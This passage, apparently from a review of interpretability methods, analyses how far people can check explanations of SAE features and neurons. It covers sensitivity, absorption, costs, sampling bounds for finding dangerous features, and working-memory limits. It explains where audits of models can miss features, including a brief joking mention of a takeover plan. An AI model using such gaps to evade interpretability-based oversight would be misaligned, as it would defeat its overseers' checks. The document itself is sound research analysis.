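To catch the "2001" mistake, someone has to look for inputs that fit the explanation and check whether the unit is active on them. Huang and colleagues did this for neurons in GPT-2 XL. An earlier project had used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 of the model's neurons and had given each explanation a simulation score. Huang and colleagues drew 300 from the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each explanation, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence.

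On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the inputs that fit their explanations (sensitivity), and 50 per cent of the inputs that activated them fit the explanations (specificity). One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as the prediction, so they call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usual practice for SAEs.

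A poor result in this test may come from the explanation or from the neuron. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two causes for SAE features by leaving out the explanation. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature, including ten of those that activate it most strongly, and cut each down to the active token and ten tokens on either side. They then had a language model write ten new passages similar to these. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

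They applied this to 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 whose explanations had an automatic score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, 23 on at most a fifth, and 8 on none. Being inactive on all ten passages doesn't prove that a feature never responds to such text, since a feature that is active on a quarter of such passages would be inactive on all ten about 6 per cent of the time. For three of the eight, the new passages also tended to begin with the words that should have activated the feature, so a lack of context may explain the result. Still, a reviewer could have seen excellent evidence for any of these explanations without learning that the feature was often inactive on new passages that fit it.

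Tian and colleagues then asked people whether the new passages resembled the old ones. For each of 102 items, an annotator saw several passages that activate a feature and one more to judge. At least one annotator was a co-author, but the annotators didn't know which kind of passage they were judging.

| Further passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real example of the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
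| A new passage that failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| A new passage written for another feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

This supports the method, but it also means that people who can't tell the failed passages from real examples would wrongly predict that the feature is active on them. The prediction tests described earlier rarely catch this error because most of their inactive passages are about something else. Some features may have arbitrary gaps, and others may follow a finer rule that nobody can work out from a handful of short passages, but the ratings can't show which is true of a given feature.

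Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000 to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a width of a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend. Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that were too rare or needed more context than the short passages contained. This excluded 51 per cent of the features they examined at the smaller width and 79 per cent at the larger, so the figures for the widest SAEs describe only the fifth of features that were easiest to test.

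A reviewer who wants to find missed cases therefore needs new passages that fit the explanation, along with near misses that shouldn't count. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a near miss might be a passage about the Bay Bridge, which would show whether the explanation is too narrow. Language models can easily write both, but the reviewer has to judge whether each passage fits, and a handful of passages gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If a feature is active on all ten new passages that fit, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74 per cent.

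### Absorption as a cause of gaps

Some gaps follow from the way researchers train SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe how a specific feature can fire in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, so the activation vector on the word "short" is s + t. The SAE can rebuild that vector in two ways:

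| | Direction of feature 1 | Direction of feature 2 | Activations on "short" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | s | t | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | s | (s + t)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1.41λ |

Both rebuild s + t exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. To keep feature 1 at zero on "short", the encoder can compute s·x − t·x, which equals 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short". Merging the two directions lowers the penalty without adding errors because "short" always starts with S. If the two occurred independently, an SAE that merged their directions would make errors whenever "short" appeared without the S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another.

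Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in a real SAE on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. One feature looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. To see which features affected the model's answer, they prompted it for the first letter of "short" and ablated features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore in a feature that a reviewer would have labelled "short".

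Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. It could therefore explain part of the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found, though that team didn't measure how much. Nearly all the direct evidence of absorption concerns spelling, because a word's first letter is easy to check. *Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on a design that arranges features in a hierarchy, still measures absorption with the first-letter test. This evidence doesn't show how often a feature for lying fails to fire because a more specific feature, say for flattery, fires instead.

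To find such a gap, the reviewer has to check which other features are active on the inputs that this feature misses, and then ablate those features. The reviewer can no longer finish one feature before starting the next, because the explanation of each depends on its neighbours.

### What the feature makes the model produce

All the evidence so far concerns the inputs that activate a feature, but a feature also changes what the model writes. People can describe an output-centric feature better by this effect than by the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance but promotes the idea of war in the model's output. Together, the inputs and the output suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade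 war" and "bidding war". A reviewer who saw only the top examples would have approved "competition in business" and missed the connection to war.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared explanations based on top examples with explanations based on the tokens that a feature promotes. To test an explanation, they turned up the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. Another language model then read the explanation and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

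For one group of Gemma-2-2B features, the judge was right 49 per cent of the time with explanations from top examples and 57 per cent with explanations from promoted tokens. Corrected for guessing, these scores become 24 and 35 per cent, so neither kind of explanation is a good guide to what a feature does when somebody turns it up. The two kinds showed no clear difference for some other SAEs, including one group on GPT-2 small. Explanations that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

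Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two explanations by hand for 100 features, using only explanations that had passed tests on both inputs and outputs. The explanations were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects of the feature and together gave a fuller account. For another 23, the output explanation was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. So even among explanations that passed, the two differed for more than half of the features.

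Output evidence can also help find inputs that activate a feature when a collection of text contains none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens that those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 576 of the features. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so the result is better evidence that the features can be active than that they matter in ordinary use.

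People find it hard to judge a feature by its effect on the model's output. Each choice in the steering test involves reading three sets of 12 short texts, in which the feature's effect may be only a slight shift of topic. Graduate students did worse at this task than the language model used as the judge. A list of the tokens a feature promotes is much quicker to read but less reliable in models with many layers.

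### Whether the model uses the feature

Increasing a feature's activation shows how its direction can affect the model's output, but not whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model relies on particular neurons by swapping activations between two prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL predicts 2024. The researchers run the same prompt again, but set the neurons whose explanation is "years" to the values they have on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on those neurons for the year, it should now predict 2001.

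Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scored explanations changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of random neurons. Only explanations about numbers did better. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept had a far larger effect, so the information was there, but the explanations were a poor way to find it. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

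The explanations may still correctly describe what activates the neurons, because a concept may be spread over hundreds of neurons, each with little effect of its own. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a feature's activity also differs from the model's use of it for SAE features of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

Part of their argument is mathematical. Running a model on natural text shows how it behaves only at the activation vectors that text produces, and ablating or steering a feature usually creates a vector outside that set. Two models could agree on every natural input and still respond differently to the intervention, so statistics on activity alone can't in general determine an intervention's effect, or even whether it makes an answer more or less likely.

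In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first for the task hardly changes this probability, whereas ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results agree with it. Where ablating a feature had any effect, predictions based on how its activity varied with the model's output got the direction of the effect right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. These figures may be below half partly because the predictions used only the last token, and so implied no change when a feature was active only earlier. Predictions from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, were right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

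A reviewer can use gradients to decide which interventions are worth running. Computing them takes only one extra pass through the model for each prompt, but they measure the effect on just one chosen output. For a feature about languages, the probability of "Turkish" is an obvious output to choose. For a test like Huang and colleagues', the reviewer has to design a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, which is fairly easy for a concept like years but much harder for deception.

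## How many features people can check

Testing a feature on near misses and a second dataset, and ablating it, all add to the time it takes to check, and a wide SAE has millions of features. How many of them people can check depends on how long each check takes, how much it costs, and how often the checkers make mistakes.

### One pass through a large dictionary

Suppose that a reviewer needs three minutes to read a feature page and judge its explanation. This is an assumption, but the results scale easily if the true figure is different. For the 34 million features in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, the work comes to

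34,000,000 × 3 minutes = 1,700,000 hours = 850 person-years

at 2,000 hours a year. The table gives the same sum for some other cases.

| What people check | Time per feature | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 million features | 3 minutes | 850 |
| Only the 12 million or so that aren't dead | 3 minutes | 300 |
| The same 12 million, with 100 random activations each at 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 1,700 |
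| The 5.5 million features of one release for Qwen3-1.7B | 3 minutes | 140 |

One reviewer working full time would check 40,000 features in a year, so a team of ten would check 1.2 per cent of the largest dictionary in that time.

At $20 an hour, 850 person-years of work would cost $34 million. A big AI company could afford that, but the checks would be limited. Three minutes is enough to look at the top examples, but that check is the most likely to pass an explanation that is too broad or too narrow. The check in the third row measures only specificity, to within about 10 percentage points, and not missed cases or the feature's effect on the model. The company would also have to repeat all of this work for the next model.

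### What a proper check costs

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, calculated the cost of a more careful check. They studied neurons in two vision models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so their results don't apply directly to SAE features. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for a few cents per task.

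Earlier crowdsourced studies had shown workers the images that activated a neuron most and asked how well a description matched them. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this hides weak activations and missed cases, so they chose a measure that is sensitive to both, the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over all images:

ρ = average of [(a − mean of a) / σₐ] × [(c − mean of c) / σ꜀]

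Here a is the activation on an image, c is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and each σ is a standard deviation. A perfect match scores 1, and an explanation unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

A hypothetical example shows why they preferred this to rating top examples. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for every picture of an owl and 0 for everything else, and that owls appear in 0.5 per cent of the images and birds of any kind in 10 per cent. The explanation "birds" fits every image that activates the neuron, so a worker who saw only those images would approve it. But its correlation with the neuron is only 0.21, because the neuron is inactive for 95 per cent of the bird images.

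The drawback is that someone has to judge whether each image in the collection shows the concept. The study used the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which has 50,000 images. Workers earned 6 cents for every 15 images, or 0.4 cents an image. With three workers for each image, checking one explanation costs 50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600.

### Rater error and rare concepts

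Paying the $600 wouldn't guarantee a good answer, because the workers make mistakes. To find out how many, Oikarinen and colleagues took five ResNet-50 neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and had nine workers judge each of 300 images. The workers' votes disagreed with ImageNet's own labels about 13 per cent of the time. (Some of those disagreements may be the labels' fault, since ImageNet gives a photograph one label even when it shows several things.)

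An error rate of 13 per cent makes workers' votes very unreliable for rare concepts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, and one worker votes on each image.

| | Lizard | No lizard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker votes "present" | 87 | 1,287 | 1,374 |
| Worker votes "absent" | 13 | 8,613 | 8,626 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 87 of the 1,374 "present" votes (6 per cent) are correct. If a neuron were active on exactly those 100 lizards, the explanation "lizards" would be perfect, but its measured correlation would be 0.21, the same score that the bad explanation "birds" got from flawless raters.

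If workers err independently, adding votes makes their answers much more reliable. A unanimous vote of "present" is right 31 per cent of the time with two workers, 75 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four. But each extra vote on every image adds $200 to the cost of checking one explanation.

The calculation also assumes that workers are equally likely to err on every image, but a worker who mistakes a salamander for a lizard probably won't see a lizard in a photograph of a lorry. If most errors come from hard images like the salamander, far more than 6 per cent of the "present" votes will be right, whereas if they come from workers clicking without looking, 6 per cent is realistic.

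Hiring experts only partly solves the problem, because many SAE features stand for things much rarer than lizards in ImageNet. If a concept appears in one in 10,000 passages, an expert with an error rate of 1 per cent would also be wrong in about 99 of every 100 "present" votes.

### Choosing the images and pooling the votes

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways. The first was to choose the images better. If people check 90 random images for a concept that appears in 1 per cent of images, there is a 40 per cent chance that none of the 90 shows it, and then they cannot estimate the correlation. The images that matter most are those where the product in the formula is large, usually because the neuron is strongly active and the concept is present.

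Nobody knows in advance which images show the concept, so the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, to guess. They then used importance sampling, drawing images with a probability roughly proportional to the size of the product, with SigLIP's guess used for c. To undo the bias, they gave less weight to images that were more likely to come up. An image 50 times as likely to come up as in a uniform draw counts for a fiftieth as much. In their tests, this reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the images. Drawing images by the neuron's activation alone gave a smaller but still substantial gain.

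The second saving came from the way they pooled votes. Let π be the probability that an image shows the concept before anyone has voted, η the error rate (0.13), m the number of votes and α the number that say "present". By Bayes' rule,

P(present | votes) = π(1−η)^α η^(m−α) / [π(1−η)^α η^(m−α) + (1−π) η^α (1−η)^(m−α)]

The researchers tried two versions of π, a fixed 1 per cent for every image and SigLIP's estimate for each image, kept between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. With SigLIP's estimates, they needed about a fifth as many votes as with other ways of pooling. Bayes' rule with the fixed 1 per cent did about as well as a simple majority vote, so nearly all of the saving came from SigLIP's estimates.

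That matters for anyone who wants to call the result a human check. The formula gives these answers when two workers vote:

| SigLIP's estimate | Both vote "present" | They disagree | Both vote "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 96% |

When the workers disagree with each other, their votes cancel and SigLIP's estimate stands. When SigLIP is very confident, its estimate outweighs two workers who both disagree with it. This is sensible because the workers are so error-prone, and it reduced the expected error at the study's budget from about 16 per cent of the true correlation to about 12 per cent. But if SigLIP consistently misjudges some concept, the workers will often be unable to correct it.

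### A thousand explanations for $720

For the main study, Oikarinen and colleagues used 90 images for each explanation and two workers for each image, which cost 90 × 2 × $0.004 = $0.72 per explanation. They compared explanations from five automatic methods for 100 random neurons from each of the two models, so checking all 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation cost $720. For one of the methods, MAIA, writing the explanations cost more than having people check them.

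The reported savings changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 version combines a 30-fold and a 5-fold saving into a total cut of about 150 times, from $108,000 to $720. The published version, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues presented in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*, lowers the two savings to about 13 and 3 times, or roughly 40 times together. Both versions compare the methods with ordinary sampling and pooling that reach the same accuracy, not with checking every image. Checking every image would have cost $600 per explanation, or $600,000 for 1,000 explanations, which is 833 times what the researchers paid.

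| Method | Cost per explanation | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every image, three workers | $600 | $600,000 |
| Ordinary sampling and pooling, from the 2025 saving | $108 | $108,000 |
| Ordinary sampling and pooling, from the published saving | $29 | $29,000 |
| Importance sampling and Bayesian pooling | $0.72 | $720 |

The third row applies the published saving to the same $720, and it is the better guide to what the two techniques are worth.

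The explanations scored poorly. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, and three of the other four averaged about 0.12. Label noise probably lowered all of these scores. Oikarinen and colleagues also suspect that the methods based on language models did worse because they used only top examples, which made their explanations too specific to cover weaker activations. Part of Linear Explanations' lead may come from SigLIP, which was used both to produce its explanations and to judge them. For ViT-B/16, its lead over the runner-up was 0.052 when the pooling used SigLIP's estimates and 0.028 when it used the fixed 1 per cent, and the standard errors there were 0.016 and 0.018.

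Checking the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary at $0.72 each would cost about $8.6 million. Text would cost more than photographs, however, because it takes longer to check. If a worker earns $10 an hour, 6 cents pays for 22 seconds, which may be enough to look at 15 photographs. Fifteen passages of 32 tokens contain about 360 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. That would raise the price to about $3 a feature and the total to about $36 million.

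Crowd workers would also have to be able to judge the features. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their workers lack expert knowledge, so the method may favour simple descriptions. Crowd workers can recognise a lizard, but few could tell whether a line of C contains a memory bug. Checking features like that would mean paying an expert's wage instead of the $3.

### What a sample can show

For many purposes, checking a random sample of features is enough. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. If reviewers check 300 random features, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each, and 70 per cent of the explanations pass, then the true share is probably between 65 and 75 per cent, whether the dictionary has 10,000 features or 34 million. Sampling is therefore a quick and sound way to compare two SAEs, or two methods of writing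 explanations.

It is much less useful for showing that something is absent. Suppose that all 300 features pass. If a share p of the dictionary is bad, the chance of finding no bad feature among 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so the reviewers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the features are bad. One per cent of 34 million is 340,000. The bound also takes for granted that a reviewer recognises a bad feature on sight. If reviewers miss one bad feature in five, it rises to about 420,000.

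Enumerative safety, the hope of ruling out dangerous behaviour by going through a complete list of features, needs something far stronger. If a dictionary of 34 million features contains k dangerous ones and reviewers check a random share f of the dictionary, the chance that they come across at least one dangerous feature is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The table shows how many checks are needed to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

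| Dangerous features in the dictionary | Checks needed | Person-years at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 million | 25 |
| 10 | 8.8 million | 220 |
| 1 | 32.3 million | 810 |

Even the 8.8 million checks would on average find only two or three of the ten. To be 95 per cent sure of finding all ten, the reviewers would have to check 99.5 per cent of the dictionary. Reviewers with some idea where to look would search there instead of at random, and could find particular dangerous features with far fewer checks. But a directed search can't put an upper limit on how many remain in the unchecked part of the dictionary.

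### The share of neurons with one main job

A much-discussed estimate from October 2026 is a good test of these limits. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers had been too pessimistic about neurons and may not need SAEs to untangle them. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. His essay reports "preliminary audits" of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and each sign counts as one pole. According to the audits, roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

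A sample can establish a claim like this one, which is about an average. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a random sample of 500 neurons from another model, GPT-2 XL. About 70 per cent of them have one main meaning, according to Cammarata, who worked with AI tools. The sampling error on that figure is only about 4 percentage points either way. A sample of the same size would put the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B within 3 points, though Cammarata offers that figure as a rough guide and warns against relying on it too heavily. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, but he calls these "relatively small samples".

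The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one job, and who decides. Software did at least part of the judging. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* to which a tool had assigned unrelated jobs. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come, which the tool missed because it used only the text before each activation. He says that people nearly always find a connection in such cases when they look in depth. He may well be right, but if people look for a connection only where the tool finds none, their corrections can only raise the share of neurons counted as having one job. It would be useful to know how often people find a second job when they recheck a neuron that seemed to have only one.

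GPT-2 XL shows how much the standard of judgement matters. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. The network has not changed since, so the rise to 70 per cent must come entirely from better tools and a different criterion. The AI newsletter thezvi similarly warns that the headline jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison.

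According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. One disputed example is the old neuron for cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata now explains as a detector of V-shapes. As further evidence, he notes that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. For most of the poles in the 90 per cent, readers have only the count, without evidence of this kind.

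The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests explanations more directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model then used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. Random text is easy to reject, as in the detection tests described earlier, and the test involved no people. Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have either one role or one whose effects far outweigh those of the rest, but they describe some as "genuinely polysemantic".

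Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report an even more favourable number, with neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each case is one neuron on one occasion, so a neuron that contributes one concept in legal text and an unrelated one in recipes might never be counted. Their 1 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so neither can confirm the other.

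Even if reviewers accept the 90 per cent in full, it doesn't support a claim that something is absent from the model. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, each with two poles, which makes about 3.3 million poles. The 2 to 4 per cent that nobody understands therefore come to between 65,000 and 130,000. Nanda also worries about combinations, Hindustan Times reports. In his joking example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be harmless alone and still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Checking every combination is out of reach. The model's 1.6 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and at three minutes a pair, checking them all would take 34 million person-years.

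Checking only the neurons that matter for a given prediction reduces the work, but not by enough. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for a token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. For one token in one layer, a reviewer who had never seen those 320 neurons would need 16 hours to read their pages. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, although these are a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

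### False discoveries in a long search

A long search also produces false alarms. Suppose that a reviewer recognises every dangerous feature and wrongly flags only one harmless feature in 1,000. In the 8.8 million checks from the earlier table, the reviewer would find two or three real cases and raise about 8,800 false alarms. Examining all of these more closely, at an hour each, would take more than four person-years. A reviewer with the crowd workers' 13 per cent error rate would raise over a million false alarms.

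Statistical searches have the same problem. If a researcher tests each feature in an SAE with 32,768 features for a link with some label, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, about 1,600 features will pass even if none is linked to the label. Statisticians therefore try to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the features that pass.

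Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with a method called knockoffs. The data are 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and the features come from an SAE on the small language model Pythia-70M. For each feature, Enkhbayar generates an artificial twin, the knockoff. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but the procedure that makes it never uses the sentiment labels. A regression then predicts sentiment from features and knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

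W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature tells the regression nothing about sentiment beyond what the other features do, its knockoff is just as likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have strongly positive ones. The method accepts features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

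(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

In Enkhbayar's data, the threshold t was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features tested reached it. By the formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or below. If the assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average, though any single run may contain more.

One of those assumptions is doubtful, because the knockoffs come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), whereas an SAE feature is typically zero on most inputs and positive on a few. If the knockoffs don't resemble the real features closely enough, the regression may select a real feature over its knockoff for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and the 10 per cent figure is no longer guaranteed.

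Enkhbayar also goes too far in concluding that the 383 features that failed, about 75 per cent of those tested, are noise or spurious correlations. A feature for place names may be real but no help in predicting whether a reviewer liked the film. Passing the test also doesn't show that a feature's explanation is right, because the method doesn't examine explanations. It does give people a shorter list of features worth reading for a given question. Reading 129 features at three minutes each takes about six and a half hours, compared with 1,600 hours for the full dictionary.

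The shorter list almost certainly leaves out features that are active only in rare circumstances. The method needs more labelled examples than features, so Enkhbayar first cut the 32,768 features down to the 512 with the highest average activation. Keeping every feature of a 34-million-feature dictionary in the test would take more than 34 million labelled examples.

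## Limits of working memory and attention

The number of features a person can check over months or years depends on hours and money, not on memory or attention, because a reviewer can write down a verdict on one feature and then forget it. Working memory limits how many features a person can think about together, which matters because a model's answer depends on many features at once. Attention limits how well a person checks the five-hundredth feature in a row, particularly if the first 499 were all fine.

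Psychologists have measured the limits of working memory and attention, but mostly with word lists, bar graphs and pictures of luggage, so applying their numbers to people who review SAE features is an inference.

### Remembering items and relating them

In a memory-span test, people hear a list at a steady pace and repeat it back. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, reports that they can recall about nine binary digits, or about five words drawn at random from a set of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit of information and each of these words carries about ten, so people recall about nine bits from the digits and about 50 from the words. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of "chunks", meaning familiar units of whatever size, rather than the amount of information.

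Seven was a rough figure, and people can raise their scores by rehearsing silently or grouping items as they hear them. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, looked at conditions that prevent this and put the limit at about four chunks. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes how psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has a few fixed slots or is a shared resource, which gives each item less precision as the number of items grows. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* argues that estimates of four and seven are compatible because they come from tasks that count different things. These disagreements matter little for a reviewer facing dozens of features.

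People also lose track of how items go together before they forget the items. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that people made more errors on longer word lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. A reviewer with a dozen features in mind might similarly remember that features for "Texas" and "capital" were active but mix up which one affected which.

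The most relevant experiment tested how many variables people can relate at once, with little to memorise. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave people bar graphs and asked them to fill in incomplete descriptions of the interactions shown. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. In a three-way interaction, that dependence depends on a third variable, and so on. People can't easily split such a problem into smaller ones, because they have to consider all the variables together.

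Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford warns that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task and reach a wrong decision, which is worse than giving up. The participants' confidence fell as the problems got harder, though, so they had some warning that the problems were too hard for them.

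### The features active on one token

A language model's SAE usually has far more than four features active on a token. For the rating study described earlier, in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) chose 81 SAEs whose average number of active features per token was as close as possible to 20, 75 or 150. Templeton and colleagues report an average of fewer than 300 active features per token for all three of their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. A wider dictionary therefore doesn't have to mean more features to consider on each token, though it does mean many more pages to read in total.

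The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. A set of n active features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Active features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 67,525 |
| 150 | 11,175 | 551,300 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 4,455,100 |

If each feature, pair or triple took three minutes, a reviewer could read the pages of the 75 features for one token at one layer in under four hours. The 2,775 pairs of those features would take 139 hours, and the triples would take about 1.7 working years.

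Combinations matter because a reviewer can understand two features perfectly and still be wrong about what they do together. Suppose that two features back each other up, so that either is enough to make the model give a certain answer:

| | Feature B active | Feature B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A active | 80% | 78% |
| Feature A ablated | 79% | 10% |

The percentages are the (invented) probability of the answer. A reviewer who ablates A alone sees a change of one point, and a reviewer who ablates B alone sees a change of two. Both would conclude that the feature hardly matters, but ablating the two together lowers the probability by 70 points. The interaction is the difference between A's effect when B is active and its effect when B is not:

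(80 − 79) − (78 − 10) = −67 points

Most of the 2,775 pairs probably have no interaction worth knowing about. The SAE's reconstruction adds the features up, so interactions arise only in the later layers of the model. A computer can also ablate every pair and list the largest interactions. The memory limit becomes a problem when a person has to work out how the forty interactions on that list fit together.

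Some of the active features are also likely to be hard for a reviewer to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a few features were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and that these tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000 features, or at most 78. But if there were 70, at least seven would be active on any given token on average, which could be a noticeable share of the features a reviewer has to explain.

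### Longer explanations and new concepts

Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured what makes an explanation slow or difficult to use. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them questions about which meals or medicines suited particular aliens, a fictional subject chosen so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to answer using lists of rules, which might, for example, map "sunny and calm" to "spices or vegetables".

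People predicted the system's recommendation (simulation), judged whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules (verification), and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict (the counterfactual task). Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules, their length, how often terms recurred, and the number of new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that came up repeatedly. Some rule lists named each new concept and defined it once, while others wrote out the combination every time.

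The table gives the estimated effects on the time people took to reach a correct answer, in seconds.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of writing them out | +13.0 | +7.9 |
| A counterfactual question instead of simulation | +8.6 to +21.0 | +13.7 to +19.9 |

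Adding a new concept slowed people down about as much as adding five or six rules. If the same holds for features, even a six-word explanation such as "base64 strings that encode plain text" will slow down a reviewer who has to learn what base64 is.

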